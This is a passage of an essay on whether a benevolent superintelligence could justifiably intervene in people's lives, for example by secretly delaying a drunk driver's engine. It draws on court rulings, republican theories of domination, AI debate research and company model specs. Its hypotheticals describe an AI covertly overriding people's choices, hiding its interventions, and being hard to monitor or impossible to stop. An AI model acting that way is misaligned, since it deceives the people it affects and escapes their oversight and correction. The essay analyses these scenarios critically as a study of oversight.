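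Justice Souter, dissenting, called "the infallible dog" a legal fiction. In one study, dogs in artificial tests gave false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time, depending on the length of the search. A false alert leads officers to open the boot and see whatever else is in it. A superintelligence would make far fewer mistakes per check but many more checks. If it checked a million people once a minute, it would make 1.44 billion checks a day, and even one error in a billion would expose one or two innocent people a day to a full search.

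Souter also worried that if a sniff isn't a search, police could take dogs through car parks and along pavements without any oversight from the courts. The justices later set one limit in Florida v. Jardines (2013), holding that officers had carried out a search when they brought a drug dog onto a man's porch, because they had entered his property to look for evidence without permission.

In *Code v2*, the legal scholar Lessig (2006) imagines a search with none of the dog's faults. The FBI releases a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It searches each computer's entire disk for a single classified document that is illegal to possess. If it finds the document, it notifies the FBI; otherwise it erases itself. It doesn't slow the computer down or report anything else, and no user learns that it was there.

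The Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, was a response to British officers who ransacked houses without suspecting anyone in particular. Lessig points out that those searches were both groundless and burdensome. The framers never had to decide which of the two they objected to, because in 1791 nobody could search everyone without disturbing anyone. The worm is unconstitutional if groundless searches are an affront to dignity, but it may be reasonable if the problem was the burden. Lessig calls this a "latent ambiguity" and thinks people today have to choose, because the original text doesn't settle it. After Jardines, a court might also object that the worm enters people's computers without permission.

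In a second version of the story, the FBI needs a warrant for each computer, but the law requires manufacturers to build every computer to accept the worm. The warrants end the groundless searches, but everybody now owns a computer that the government can enter. A superintelligence that could jam any gun or delay any engine would need the same kind of access. Even if it used that access only on dangerous people, everyone else's guns and engines would still be open to it.

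### A nap in a stranger's bed

In both countries the dispute is partly about whether something can wrong a person without affecting her. In a well-known example, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein lets himself into your home while you are at the office, without damaging the lock, and takes a nap in your bed. He brings clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves everything as it was. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, agrees that Ripstein does you no harm but clearly wrongs you.

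In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein uses harmless wrongs like this one to argue against John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. He would replace it with a sovereignty principle, which gives everyone a sphere in which they answer only to themselves. You decide who sleeps in your bed, so the nap is wrong even if you could never find out. The same reasoning applies to the woman who has had five drinks, because somebody else decided when her own car would start.

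People who think only effects on someone's life matter can accept that the nap is harmless and therefore not wrong. Tony Doyle's *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) similarly argues that secretly watching someone is not wrong if nobody ever discovers or publicises it. Doyle would still punish voyeurs severely when they are caught, because discovery can do grave harm.

Healey's reply seems better. He argues that people's interests can explain which rules they may insist on, even if a particular breach sets back no interest. You could reasonably reject a rule that let others use your bed whenever they liked, because you have interests in privacy and in running your own life. You may therefore expect people to keep out, and a stranger who comes in wrongs you even if it does you no harm.

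This reply is harder to apply to a superintelligence. A general permission to use other people's beds is bad partly because everyone would know about it and buy stronger locks. A policy known only to the superintelligence would have no such effects. Healey also considers whether people have an interest in controlling what happens to them and their property, apart from any further effect on their lives. He is sympathetic to this idea in many cases but doubts that it explains every harmless wrong. If people do have that interest, a hidden policy would set it back millions of times.

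Hidden interventions might also be discovered. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being discovered, a million of them have a 63% chance of producing at least one discovery. One would be enough to make people wonder whether their past mishaps, such as a flat battery, had been interventions too.

This doesn't show that hidden interventions are always wrong. The intruder in Ripstein's example only wants a nap, whereas the superintelligence acts to keep a pedestrian alive. If an unfelt act can wrong someone, it should have to pass the same tests as any other interference, and some will pass.

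### Medicine hidden in food

English judges have had to decide whether an intervention is less restrictive when the person doesn't know about it. The Court of Protection, which makes decisions for adults who lack the mental capacity to make their own, sometimes allows carers to hide medicine in a patient's food or drink.

The Court of Appeal's *Re A (Covert Medication)* (2024) concerns a woman, known as A, with autism and a mild learning disability. She had not gone through puberty by the age of 18 because of a hormonal condition. Hormone tablets would have solved this, but she refused them, and a judge found that her mother had failed to encourage her or had actively put her off. In April 2019 the court moved her to a care home. She kept refusing, even after the court stopped all contact with her mother. From December 2020 staff offered her the tablets every day, and when she said no, they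 crushed them into her food.

It worked, and she went through puberty apparently without wondering why. But keeping the secret required many other restrictions. The court excluded the mother and her lawyers from the hearings about the medicine, and for two years they took part in other hearings without knowing about the closed ones. When a new judge, Mr Justice Poole, told the mother, he had to forbid her to tell her daughter. Everyone who took part in the closed hearings agreed with the plan, so nobody was there to appeal.

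In 2024 Poole J ordered that the secret medication should end, that someone should tell A about it, and that she should go home. A would benefit from hormones for the rest of her life, so the deception might have to last just as long. Her doctor compared telling her to deliberately stepping on a landmine when there might be a way through the minefield. The judge thought there was no safe way through, because one mistake by one person on one day would be enough to reveal the deception. Even if the chance of a slip is only 1 in 10,000 each day, the chance of at least one in 50 years is 84%. The judge also thought that honesty might be the best way to get her to agree to treatment.

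The local authority and A's own legal representative appealed and lost (Local Government Lawyer, *Council and Official Solicitor fail in appeal over administration of covert medication*). A moved home in July 2024. Martin (2024), a clinical psychologist who observed the next hearing that October, reports that A was taking the tablets by choice. According to the mother's lawyer, A's mother had persuaded her in a day, after others had tried for five years.

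A blood test in September had not shown the expected hormone levels, though the hospital doctor thought her illness at the time might explain it. She also went home at about the time she learned the truth, so it is hard to tell which changed her mind. Still, people kept up a deception for years to achieve something she may have been willing to do openly under other conditions.

*An NHS Trust v XB & Ors* (2020), a Court of Protection case with a different result, concerns a man in a high-security hospital whose blood pressure was so high that a cardiologist put his chance of dying within two years at 80%. He had paranoid schizophrenia and didn't believe the diagnosis. His doctors put the medicine in his coffee. After two months he found out, and he refused to take it openly, although a psychiatrist wrote to him explaining that it might save his life. The following March he signed an agreement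 to take it, but he withdrew twelve days later. In April the doctors went back to giving it secretly.

Treating him by force would probably have raised his blood pressure further, and no long-acting injection was available, so secrecy seems to have been necessary. The judge held that the covert treatment was lawful, but she still called it a "serious interference" with his private life and said the hospital should have come to court much earlier.

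She was right to treat secrecy as part of the interference. Secrecy spares people fear and humiliation, and for some patients that may matter most. But it also prevents them from objecting, correcting a mistake or making other plans. The woman who believes her battery is failing may pay a mechanic to replace a good one. The chemist whose chemicals secretly no longer burn might spend months trying to understand why his experiments fail. If we count these harms, the secret alteration no longer looks milder than an extinguisher.

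### Telling people afterwards

Some measures, such as phone taps, work only if the person doesn't know about them at the time. But the police can often tell the suspect about a tap when the investigation is over, and European courts have made this an important safeguard.

In Klass v. Germany (1978), the European Court of Human Rights considered a German law that let the authorities secretly read letters and listen to telephone calls. The applicants couldn't show that they had been monitored, but the judges held that the law's mere existence interfered with everyone it might apply to, because it threatened them with surveillance. They still upheld the law, partly because the authorities had to tell people about the surveillance as soon as this would no longer endanger its purpose, though the judges accepted that some people would never be told.

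In Roman Zakharov v. Russia (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation where the authorities never had to tell people that their calls had been intercepted, and where people could complain only if they could prove the interception. Britain had no general duty to notify either, but in 2010 the court accepted its system because anyone who suspected surveillance could complain to a special tribunal without proof. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities who access stored phone and internet data must tell the people affected once doing so can no longer harm the investigation.

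These rules in effect require the secrecy to be necessary, separately from the measure itself. Even if a superintelligence has to hide an intervention for ten minutes, it needs another reason to hide it for ten years. It could delay the woman's engine without telling her, then message her the next morning. She can then complain if she disagrees with its estimate of the danger, and she won't buy a needless new battery.

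Telling people about every intervention would also cause problems. A million delays would mean a million messages, and some of them would be more upsetting than the delays. People might also learn how to avoid the next intervention. The superintelligence could let each person choose between immediate messages, a yearly list, and an answer only on request, so that anyone who never hears about an intervention has at least chosen not to.

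### Whether influence survives disclosure

Secrecy is necessary only if the same measure would work less well in the open. Researchers have tested this directly for defaults, a mild kind of influence. A default is the option people get if they don't actively choose another, such as a pre-ticked box on a form. Critics often assume that defaults work because nobody notices them.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues asked more than 700 people to fill in a hypothetical form about their medical care at the end of life. The preselected answers favoured prolonging life for some people and comfort for others. The researchers told some people about these defaults beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The defaults still influenced people's choices.

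*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns et al., 2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which nearly 300 participants each received €10 and could give some of it to reduce carbon emissions. A default of €8 raised contributions. Telling people that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both did not significantly weaken the effect. But with fewer than 60 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate reduction.

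*Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) reports a similar result from experiments on consumer choices. People considered disclosed defaults fairer, but disclosure did little to reduce their influence. The researchers explain that people don't know how to correct for a default even when they know about it. Asking people to think of reasons for choosing the other option did weaken the default's influence.

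So a superintelligence that relied on defaults would rarely have a good reason to hide them. But if people can't resist a default even when they know about it, disclosure may not give them back much control over their choice. It does still let them complain about the default or ask for a different one.

These results do not generalise to every intervention, because most participants probably had no strong objection to what the default favoured. The man with high blood pressure did object, and disclosure ended his treatment. An arsonist who learned that his lighter would fail would bring another one. Secrecy is therefore most likely to be necessary against determined people, and even they can often be told afterwards. It is much harder to justify against the many people whose small risks a superintelligence could easily act on, and most of whom would go along with the intervention if told.

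### The Protector God and a world with better rules

Tegmark's Protector God, as Conn summarises it, hides its help and preserves people's feeling of control. Whether the secrecy is necessary depends on how one describes the guardian's aim. An open guardian could usually prevent disasters just as well, but only a hidden one could preserve the feeling of control. A court that accepted preserving that feeling as the aim would therefore have approved the secrecy before it reached the necessity test.

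In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two dangers of receiving help from a much stronger agent. The help may be so powerful that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them, as with the $250 gift. Or people may believe the help is so reliable that they stop making an effort. He compares this to parents giving their children enormous trust funds. The children could still do plenty, but some have too little reason to.

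Hiding the help might solve the second problem, since people won't rely on a rescuer they don't believe in. Yudkowsky considers pretending that no help will come and then helping anyway, but remarks that this didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke when they ran America's central bank. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but his main objection is that people care about more than their own feelings. Someone who wants to steer her own life doesn't get what she wants by falsely believing that she does, just as someone who wants to be loved doesn't get that from a convincing puppet. Deception also doesn't remove the first danger, because the hidden helper still decides how things turn out.

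His alternative starts from the way courts follow precedent. He once thought this was misplaced respect for the past, until he learned that it makes the law predictable, so that people can plan around it. He suggests that a superintelligence could give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and otherwise leave them alone. People could then treat those rules as they treat gravity, learning how it works and building aeroplanes accordingly rather than praying to it to spare them.

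A public rule isn't obviously less restrictive than unseen help. Suppose the rule is that no car starts for anyone over the alcohol limit. One evening, 1,000 people in a city drink and would like to drive home, and 50 of them would seriously endanger somebody. An unseen helper could delay only those 50 cars, while the rule stops all 1,000 people from driving. But the 1,000 know about the rule beforehand and can take the bus into town, whereas the 50 find out at midnight that their cars won't start and never learn why. The rule is less restrictive in total only if a restriction people can plan around is less than a twentieth as burdensome as an unexplained surprise. That could be true in a city with good night buses, but is probably false in a village.

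A rule can also restrict a person more than a guardian does. If a climber wants her life to depend on her own skill, a hidden drone spoils one climb, and she could at least ask a visible drone to leave. If the new laws of nature made all falls harmless, she could not find a dangerous climb anywhere.

Exceptions, such as one for the woman who needs to fetch insulin for a friend, would make the rules milder. But each exception makes the rules harder to learn, and ten yes-or-no conditions can distinguish 1,024 situations. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the rules people really want might be so complicated that only an intelligence could apply them. People would then be living under case-by-case decisions again, but the decision-maker would be harder to recognise. Yudkowsky says that modern legal systems already fail his standard because no one can know all the regulations.

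Clear rules are also easier to evade. An arsonist who knows exactly which liquids no longer burn will use a different one. To stop him, the rules would have to cover far more materials and restrict far more harmless people, so some case-by-case intervention seems unavoidable against determined attackers.

Perhaps people could have most of the predictability without such simple rules. In the comments on *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky noted that people can predict judges' reasoning, although it is complicated, because they think in similar ways themselves. He added that beings smarter than humans would be less predictable. But people could ask a superintelligence what it was going to do. Before her third drink, the woman could ask what would happen if she later tried to drive, and the superintelligence could commit to its answer. She could then plan her evening, although she would depend on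 the superintelligence for advice about its own behaviour, which is hardly the independence that Yudkowsky had in mind.

The 2018 number-plate ruling suggests a simpler compromise. Bavarian drivers don't know where the next scanner is, but the law has to state the reasons for which the police may use one. A superintelligence could likewise publish how high a risk must be before it delays a car and how soon it will tell the driver, and still decide each case on its own facts. Drivers couldn't foresee every delay, but they would know that delays happen and what conditions a justified delay has to meet.

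## Who checks that no milder means existed

A published rule about when a superintelligence may delay a car protects drivers only if somebody can check whether the superintelligence followed it. They can easily check whether it told the driver by the promised hour, but necessity is much harder to check, because it depends on whether milder means that nobody used would have worked. Even a benevolent superintelligence would need checking, because it might rank privacy and movement differently from the people it restricts, and they could hardly know it was benevolent without examining what it did.

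### Who has to prove what

Under Canada's Oakes test, someone who challenges a law only has to show that it limits a right. The government must then justify the limit. According to the Department of Justice Canada, it must do so on the balance of probabilities, meaning the justification has to be more likely right than wrong. The department advises officials to have evidence of why they did not choose less intrusive measures that would have worked equally well. It also advises them to start preparing this evidence while developing the policy, in a form they can make public.

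A superintelligence could keep perfect records of this kind. But Canadian judges may ask for less evidence when a law interferes only mildly with a right, and the government may not need social science evidence if the limit is very slight. Under that approach, a superintelligence that only ever intervened very mildly might have little to prove about any of its interventions.

The American rule on prisoners' religious practice is stricter. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas wanted to grow a half-inch beard. The prison let men with skin conditions grow quarter-inch beards but made no exception for religion. Under a federal statute, he first had to prove that his belief was sincere and that the ban substantially burdened his religious practice. The prison then had to prove that forbidding this particular man's beard was the least restrictive means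 of serving a compelling interest.

Officials argued that the prisoner could hide razors or drugs in his beard, or shave it off to disguise himself. The justices unanimously ruled for the prisoner, reasoning that guards could search the beard or have him run a comb through it, and could photograph him with and without it. The lower courts had accepted the officials' word as experts on prison security. The justices agreed that judges should respect this expertise, but held that the statute does not permit "unquestioning deference".

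Canadian judges defer more to the legislature when the evidence conflicts or a law has to balance the interests of competing groups. They defer less in criminal cases, where the government is the individual's only opponent. The European Court of Human Rights deferred heavily when it upheld Britain's ban on political advertising.

The argument from expertise would be far stronger for a superintelligence than for a prison warden, because the superintelligence would know more than any judge about whatever it was doing. But Arkansas lost partly because of two arguments that required hardly any knowledge of prisons. Its officials allowed longer hair on the head, which is a better hiding place than a short beard, and most other American prison systems allowed half-inch beards. There may be no equals to compare a superintelligence with, but people could still check whether it treated similar cases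 alike. If it delayed engines in one town and locked cars in another, it would have to explain the difference.

The prisoner in Arkansas had also suggested alternatives. Justice Sotomayor wrote in a separate opinion that officials need not refute "every conceivable option", and quoted an earlier ruling that they only have to refute the alternatives the challenger offers. Later in 2015, a federal appeals court upheld Alabama's refusal to let Native American prisoners wear their hair long, noting in *Ricky Knight v. Leslie Thompson* that the prisoners had "not presented any less restrictive alternative" that could contain the risks. So the government officially has the burden of proof, but in practice the challenger has to propose a less restrictive alternative.

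### Finding one option and ruling out all the others

The courts have a good reason for this compromise. To show that a measure M was unnecessary, a challenger needs one available alternative N that works at least as well and restricts less. The comb was enough. To show that M was necessary, the government would have to prove that

for every available N, e(N) < e(M) or i(N) ≥ i(M).

A complete proof that no milder means existed is possible when the list of options is closed. If a car's supervisor can only brake, at up to 9 m/s², arithmetic shows that at 30 m/s it must start braking by the time the obstacle is 50 metres away. If it can also steer, it may be able to wait longer, which the braking calculation doesn't take into account. Nobody has a closed list of ways to keep people in a city from driving drunk.

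Requiring the challenger to name an alternative is tolerable between humans, because a prisoner can think of about as many ways to search a beard as a warden can. It would work badly against a superintelligence. Suppose the superintelligence has 10,000 ways to keep the woman who has had five drinks from driving, and people can think of 50 of them. If one of the 10,000 is milder than the means used and just as effective, and is equally likely to be any of them, there is a 0.5% chance that people will think of it. The superintelligence would therefore probably refute every alternative people proposed and win the challenge, even though a milder means existed.

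The opposite rule would treat every intervention as unnecessary until the superintelligence had ruled out every alternative, so the superintelligence could never act. It would be more workable to require the superintelligence to disclose the mildest options it had rejected and why. People could then check its reasoning without having to think of those options themselves. They would still depend on it to list the options honestly, and the list would leave out any option it had not thought of.

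### A second AI as the challenger

Another AI might be imaginative enough to do the challenger's work. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge and rewarding the one that convinces the judge. They hoped a human judge could assess arguments that people would never have thought of themselves, as long as an equally able opponent pointed out the flaws.

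In the mathematical model of debate, a judge with limited computing power can decide questions about very long chains of moves and replies if the debaters are perfect. Whether a milder means existed is a relatively simple question of this kind. The challenger names its best candidate, and the superintelligence tries to refute it. If a perfect challenger loses before a reliable judge, no milder means existed.

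Irving and his colleagues tested debate with a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two opposing debaters chose them. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes debate as a form of oversight that is feasible with limited resources.

Real debaters are not perfect, and some arguments are easier to make than to check. A dishonest debater can break its case into so many steps that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't feasibly find it. A superintelligence could similarly sort its options into thousands of families and give a reason for rejecting each. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation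 as its opponent uses. Their proof depends on assumptions about how stable the argument is, and the rules offer little help to a challenger much weaker than its opponent.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues, estimates how often weaker AIs could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale. The overseers would succeed 51.7% of the time in debates, but only 10% of the time at detecting a backdoor hidden in code. Looking for a milder option that a stronger AI has missed or concealed seems more like the second task. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

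A challenger that often fails can still be useful if people know how often it fails. Suppose a milder means exists in half of all cases, and the challenger finds it in 90% of those. When the challenger finds nothing, there is still a 9% chance that a milder means existed. If it finds only half of them, the chance is 33%. People could estimate its success rate by slipping in invented cases for which they already know a milder means. But someone must have thought of the milder means in each invented case, so a high score would be only weak evidence that the challenger can find options humans can't imagine.

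A challenger rewarded for every option it proposes will propose thousands. Rewarding it only when the judge accepts an option avoids this, but gives it a reason to mislead the judge, and AI already out-persuades elite human debaters. A partial remedy is to try the proposed option in some low-risk cases and see whether it works as well as the challenger predicted.

No experiment can settle whether locking a woman's car is worse than phoning her sister. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that such disagreement leaves a "justificatory gap". Nobody can prove which values are correct, so advocates of democratic approaches want to give everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this is enough on its own and lean towards combining it with expert judgement. A second AI could then look for options and predict their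 effects, and people could decide how to rank the options.

The second AI would also need to know nearly as much about the woman as the first does. Otherwise it couldn't suggest waiting for her friend to come downstairs. With this check, two AIs would be watching her.

### The kind master

Even if the checking worked and the superintelligence always used the mildest means, republican political theorists would still regard the people living under it as unfree. Philip Pettit, the best-known of them today, defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see them.

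*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) illustrates this with a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master permits it, and he will probably try to please the master to keep that permission. Interference also need not involve domination. The laws of a well-run democracy restrict people, but citizens can contest them and vote the government out. Pettit holds that freedom requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no consequence for themselves. A superintelligence that could delay any engine would be such a doorkeeper even on a night when it delayed none.

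*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. It starts from a 1970 remark by the computer scientist Marvin Minsky that, if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Pets remain pets even when their owners are kind, and a ruler who interferes only for our own good can still be a dictator.

Sparrow considers whether it would help if the superintelligence asked people what they wanted and then did it. On the republican view, power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". The government must give reasons that citizens accept, and they must be able to stop it if they are not convinced, ultimately by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could satisfy the first condition by listening, but writers on the subject generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

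Sparrow also thinks it would not be enough to guarantee that a superintelligence would never want to harm anyone, because it could still do so if it wanted to. It would have to be unable to act against people's interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build this limit into one, and points out that fixing its motives forever would be dangerous if its idea of our interests differed from our own.

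Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow thinks that nobody could do this with a superintelligence, and that people would start to pander to it as pets do to their owners. He concludes that if AI research might produce a superintelligence, we should reconsider doing it at all.

### The same argument against God

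Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, breaks this argument down into three premises:

1. Freedom is something we ought to want.
2. Anyone who wants freedom should also want not to be dominated.
3. Anyone who wants not to be dominated should hope that nobody ever builds a superintelligence, even a friendly one.

Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God. An all-powerful and perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right, we should hope that God does not exist. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has to reject one of the premises, and Luck rejects the first.

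Luck imagines a future in which people have become decadent and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. They destroy or subjugate all other sentient life unless their superintelligence can act against their interests, in which case it stops them. The second outcome is better, even though the superintelligence dominates people in it, so Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while someone could still stop us when that would be right. The philosopher Anca Gheaus takes a similar view of parents, who inevitably dominate their children and should do so as little as they can.

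The comparison with God is less persuasive to people who wouldn't welcome God either. Luck also describes God as good by definition, whereas people would have to find out whether a superintelligence was good. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

The example of the aliens is a better argument, because it shows a drawback of human control. People who can stop the superintelligence can also stop it from protecting their victims. A republican might reply that democratic states, which answer to courts and voters, already keep their citizens from attacking foreigners, but in Luck's story the voters want the attack.

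### Whether a rule would answer Sparrow

A superintelligence that imposed the least restrictive means on itself would come close to Luck's ideal, but it would not answer Sparrow's objection. It would still be a master, though a kinder one, because it could abandon the rule whenever it liked. Prussians were in much the same position after Svarez lectured to the crown prince, and this changed only when a court could annul police orders.

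A rule that somebody else could enforce would answer part of the objection, because the woman with the slow engine could contest the choice of means and win. But the rule covers only means, and Pettit wants every interest and idea that guides the use of power to be open to challenge, so the woman would also need a way to contest the threshold of harm. And the enforcer would have to be able to stop a superintelligence. If only another superintelligence could do that, she would depend on the enforcer's goodwill instead. Several superintelligences could perhaps restrain one another and leave the final decision to a human vote, as long as they didn't agree to ignore the vote.

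A more reliable way to limit domination is to give the superintelligence less power from the start, for instance no connection to people's cars and guns. This conflicts with the necessity test, because mild means such as jamming a gun depend on that access. Looking for milder interventions is therefore a reason to extend the permanent power to interfere that republicans object to. Somebody who accepts both principles has to decide how much harsher a rare intervention may be in exchange for less of that power. A compromise is possible if, as Pettit thinks, domination comes in degrees.

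People can also authorise interventions in advance. Pettit observes that an alcoholic may thank you for locking up the drinks. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise an AI to help them live up to their own long-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. The woman could tell the superintelligence one morning to delay starting her engine whenever she has drunk too much. To keep control, she would have to be able to cancel the arrangement, but not while she is drunk. Requiring a day's notice would probably be enough to prevent that. An arsonist, however, would never agree to such an arrangement.

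### Asking others before acting

The humble, cautious superintelligence in Schwitzgebel's *Humble Superintelligence* would also be "multilateral". Before acting, it would seek approval from people and from other superintelligences with different designs or goals. It would present both sides of an argument evenhandedly and would not manipulate anyone into agreeing. Schwitzgebel worries that standard theories of rational choice make everyone a "decider for the world". If an outcome requires only one agent to act, a single dissenter can bring it about even if 99% think it is a mistake.

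Suppose there are 20 superintelligences, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a city needs a drastic intervention. If any of them may act alone, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, but the chance is practically zero if a majority must agree. Superintelligences with similar training would probably make similar mistakes, though, which is a good reason to include people and differently designed systems in the decision.

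Emergencies are a hard test for this proposal. Other AIs might reply in a fraction of a second, so there would be time to consult them even about a man who is going to shoot somebody in ten seconds. People are much slower. If the supervisor with strong brakes had to wait ten seconds for a person's approval, a car at 30 m/s would travel 300 metres during the wait. The supervisor would have to ask when the obstacle was 350 metres away, but most drivers would brake by themselves long before the last moment. The person would receive many requests about drivers who were in no real danger, and would probably start approving them without looking. If the supervisor waited until the last moment instead, nobody would have time to check its decision.

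In many countries, police may enter a home without a warrant to save a life, and a court can examine their reasons afterwards. As a similar compromise, people could approve certain kinds of emergency intervention in advance and review each case later. But the superintelligence would then decide what counted as an emergency. The exception shouldn't apply if it could have foreseen the danger and asked for approval earlier, although earlier requests would involve many more people who would turn out to be harmless.

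Many mild interventions are reversible, which helps. The superintelligence could keep the woman's car from starting for ten minutes while it asks somebody whether to intervene, and let the car start if the answer is no. Perhaps it should take only reversible steps on its own authority, and need approval for anything permanent. When only a permanent step would work, such as killing the gunman, people would need to have decided in advance whether to allow it.

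Schwitzgebel also imagines a Daoist superintelligence that values people roughly as a nature lover values wild animals, and lets events take their "sometimes painful course". It would presumably let the gunman shoot. A reader, Jared Harris, objected that this attitude could also lead to invisible manipulation of the less powerful, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

### What AI companies ask of their models

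AI companies already have to decide what a model should do when it thinks a user or developer is wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to "human intent and oversight".

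*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage most relevant to intervention, which warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they may regret it, but it may not act as if they had already changed their mind. This would rule out much of what a superintelligence could do with good predictions, including the gift of $250. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists human agency among the five values and describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

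OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be making moral judgments over a very broad range of questions. Sparrow might welcome this restraint but would point out that OpenAI still writes the rules.

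According to Mowshowitz, a model that expects a person to regret a request should check with them, ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative. It should report its disagreements openly and support attempts to correct it or shut it down. These steps are all mild, but the model doesn't have to compare every available means and choose the least restrictive. OpenAI moved the principle of controlling side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets this change, but it may make little practical difference.

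Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", published in THE Journal that month, reports that the code ranks human control above finishing a task. The code requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models comes closer to a preference for the smallest step. Claude may object by raising concerns, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part. When it objects, Claude should aim to stay out of something wrong rather than to steer the outcome. The constitution also favours pausing for human confirmation before a potentially destructive action.

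An assistant that followed these documents could warn the woman who has had five drinks and offer to call a taxi, but it could not secretly delay her engine on its own initiative. If she drove anyway and hit a pedestrian, the assistant's very mild means would have failed. Accepting that risk is reasonable while nobody can reliably verify a model's judgement, but a superintelligence under the same limits would rarely stop anyone determined to do harm.

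The documents also describe only what the companies want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that people can find out how well the models reflect it only by using them.
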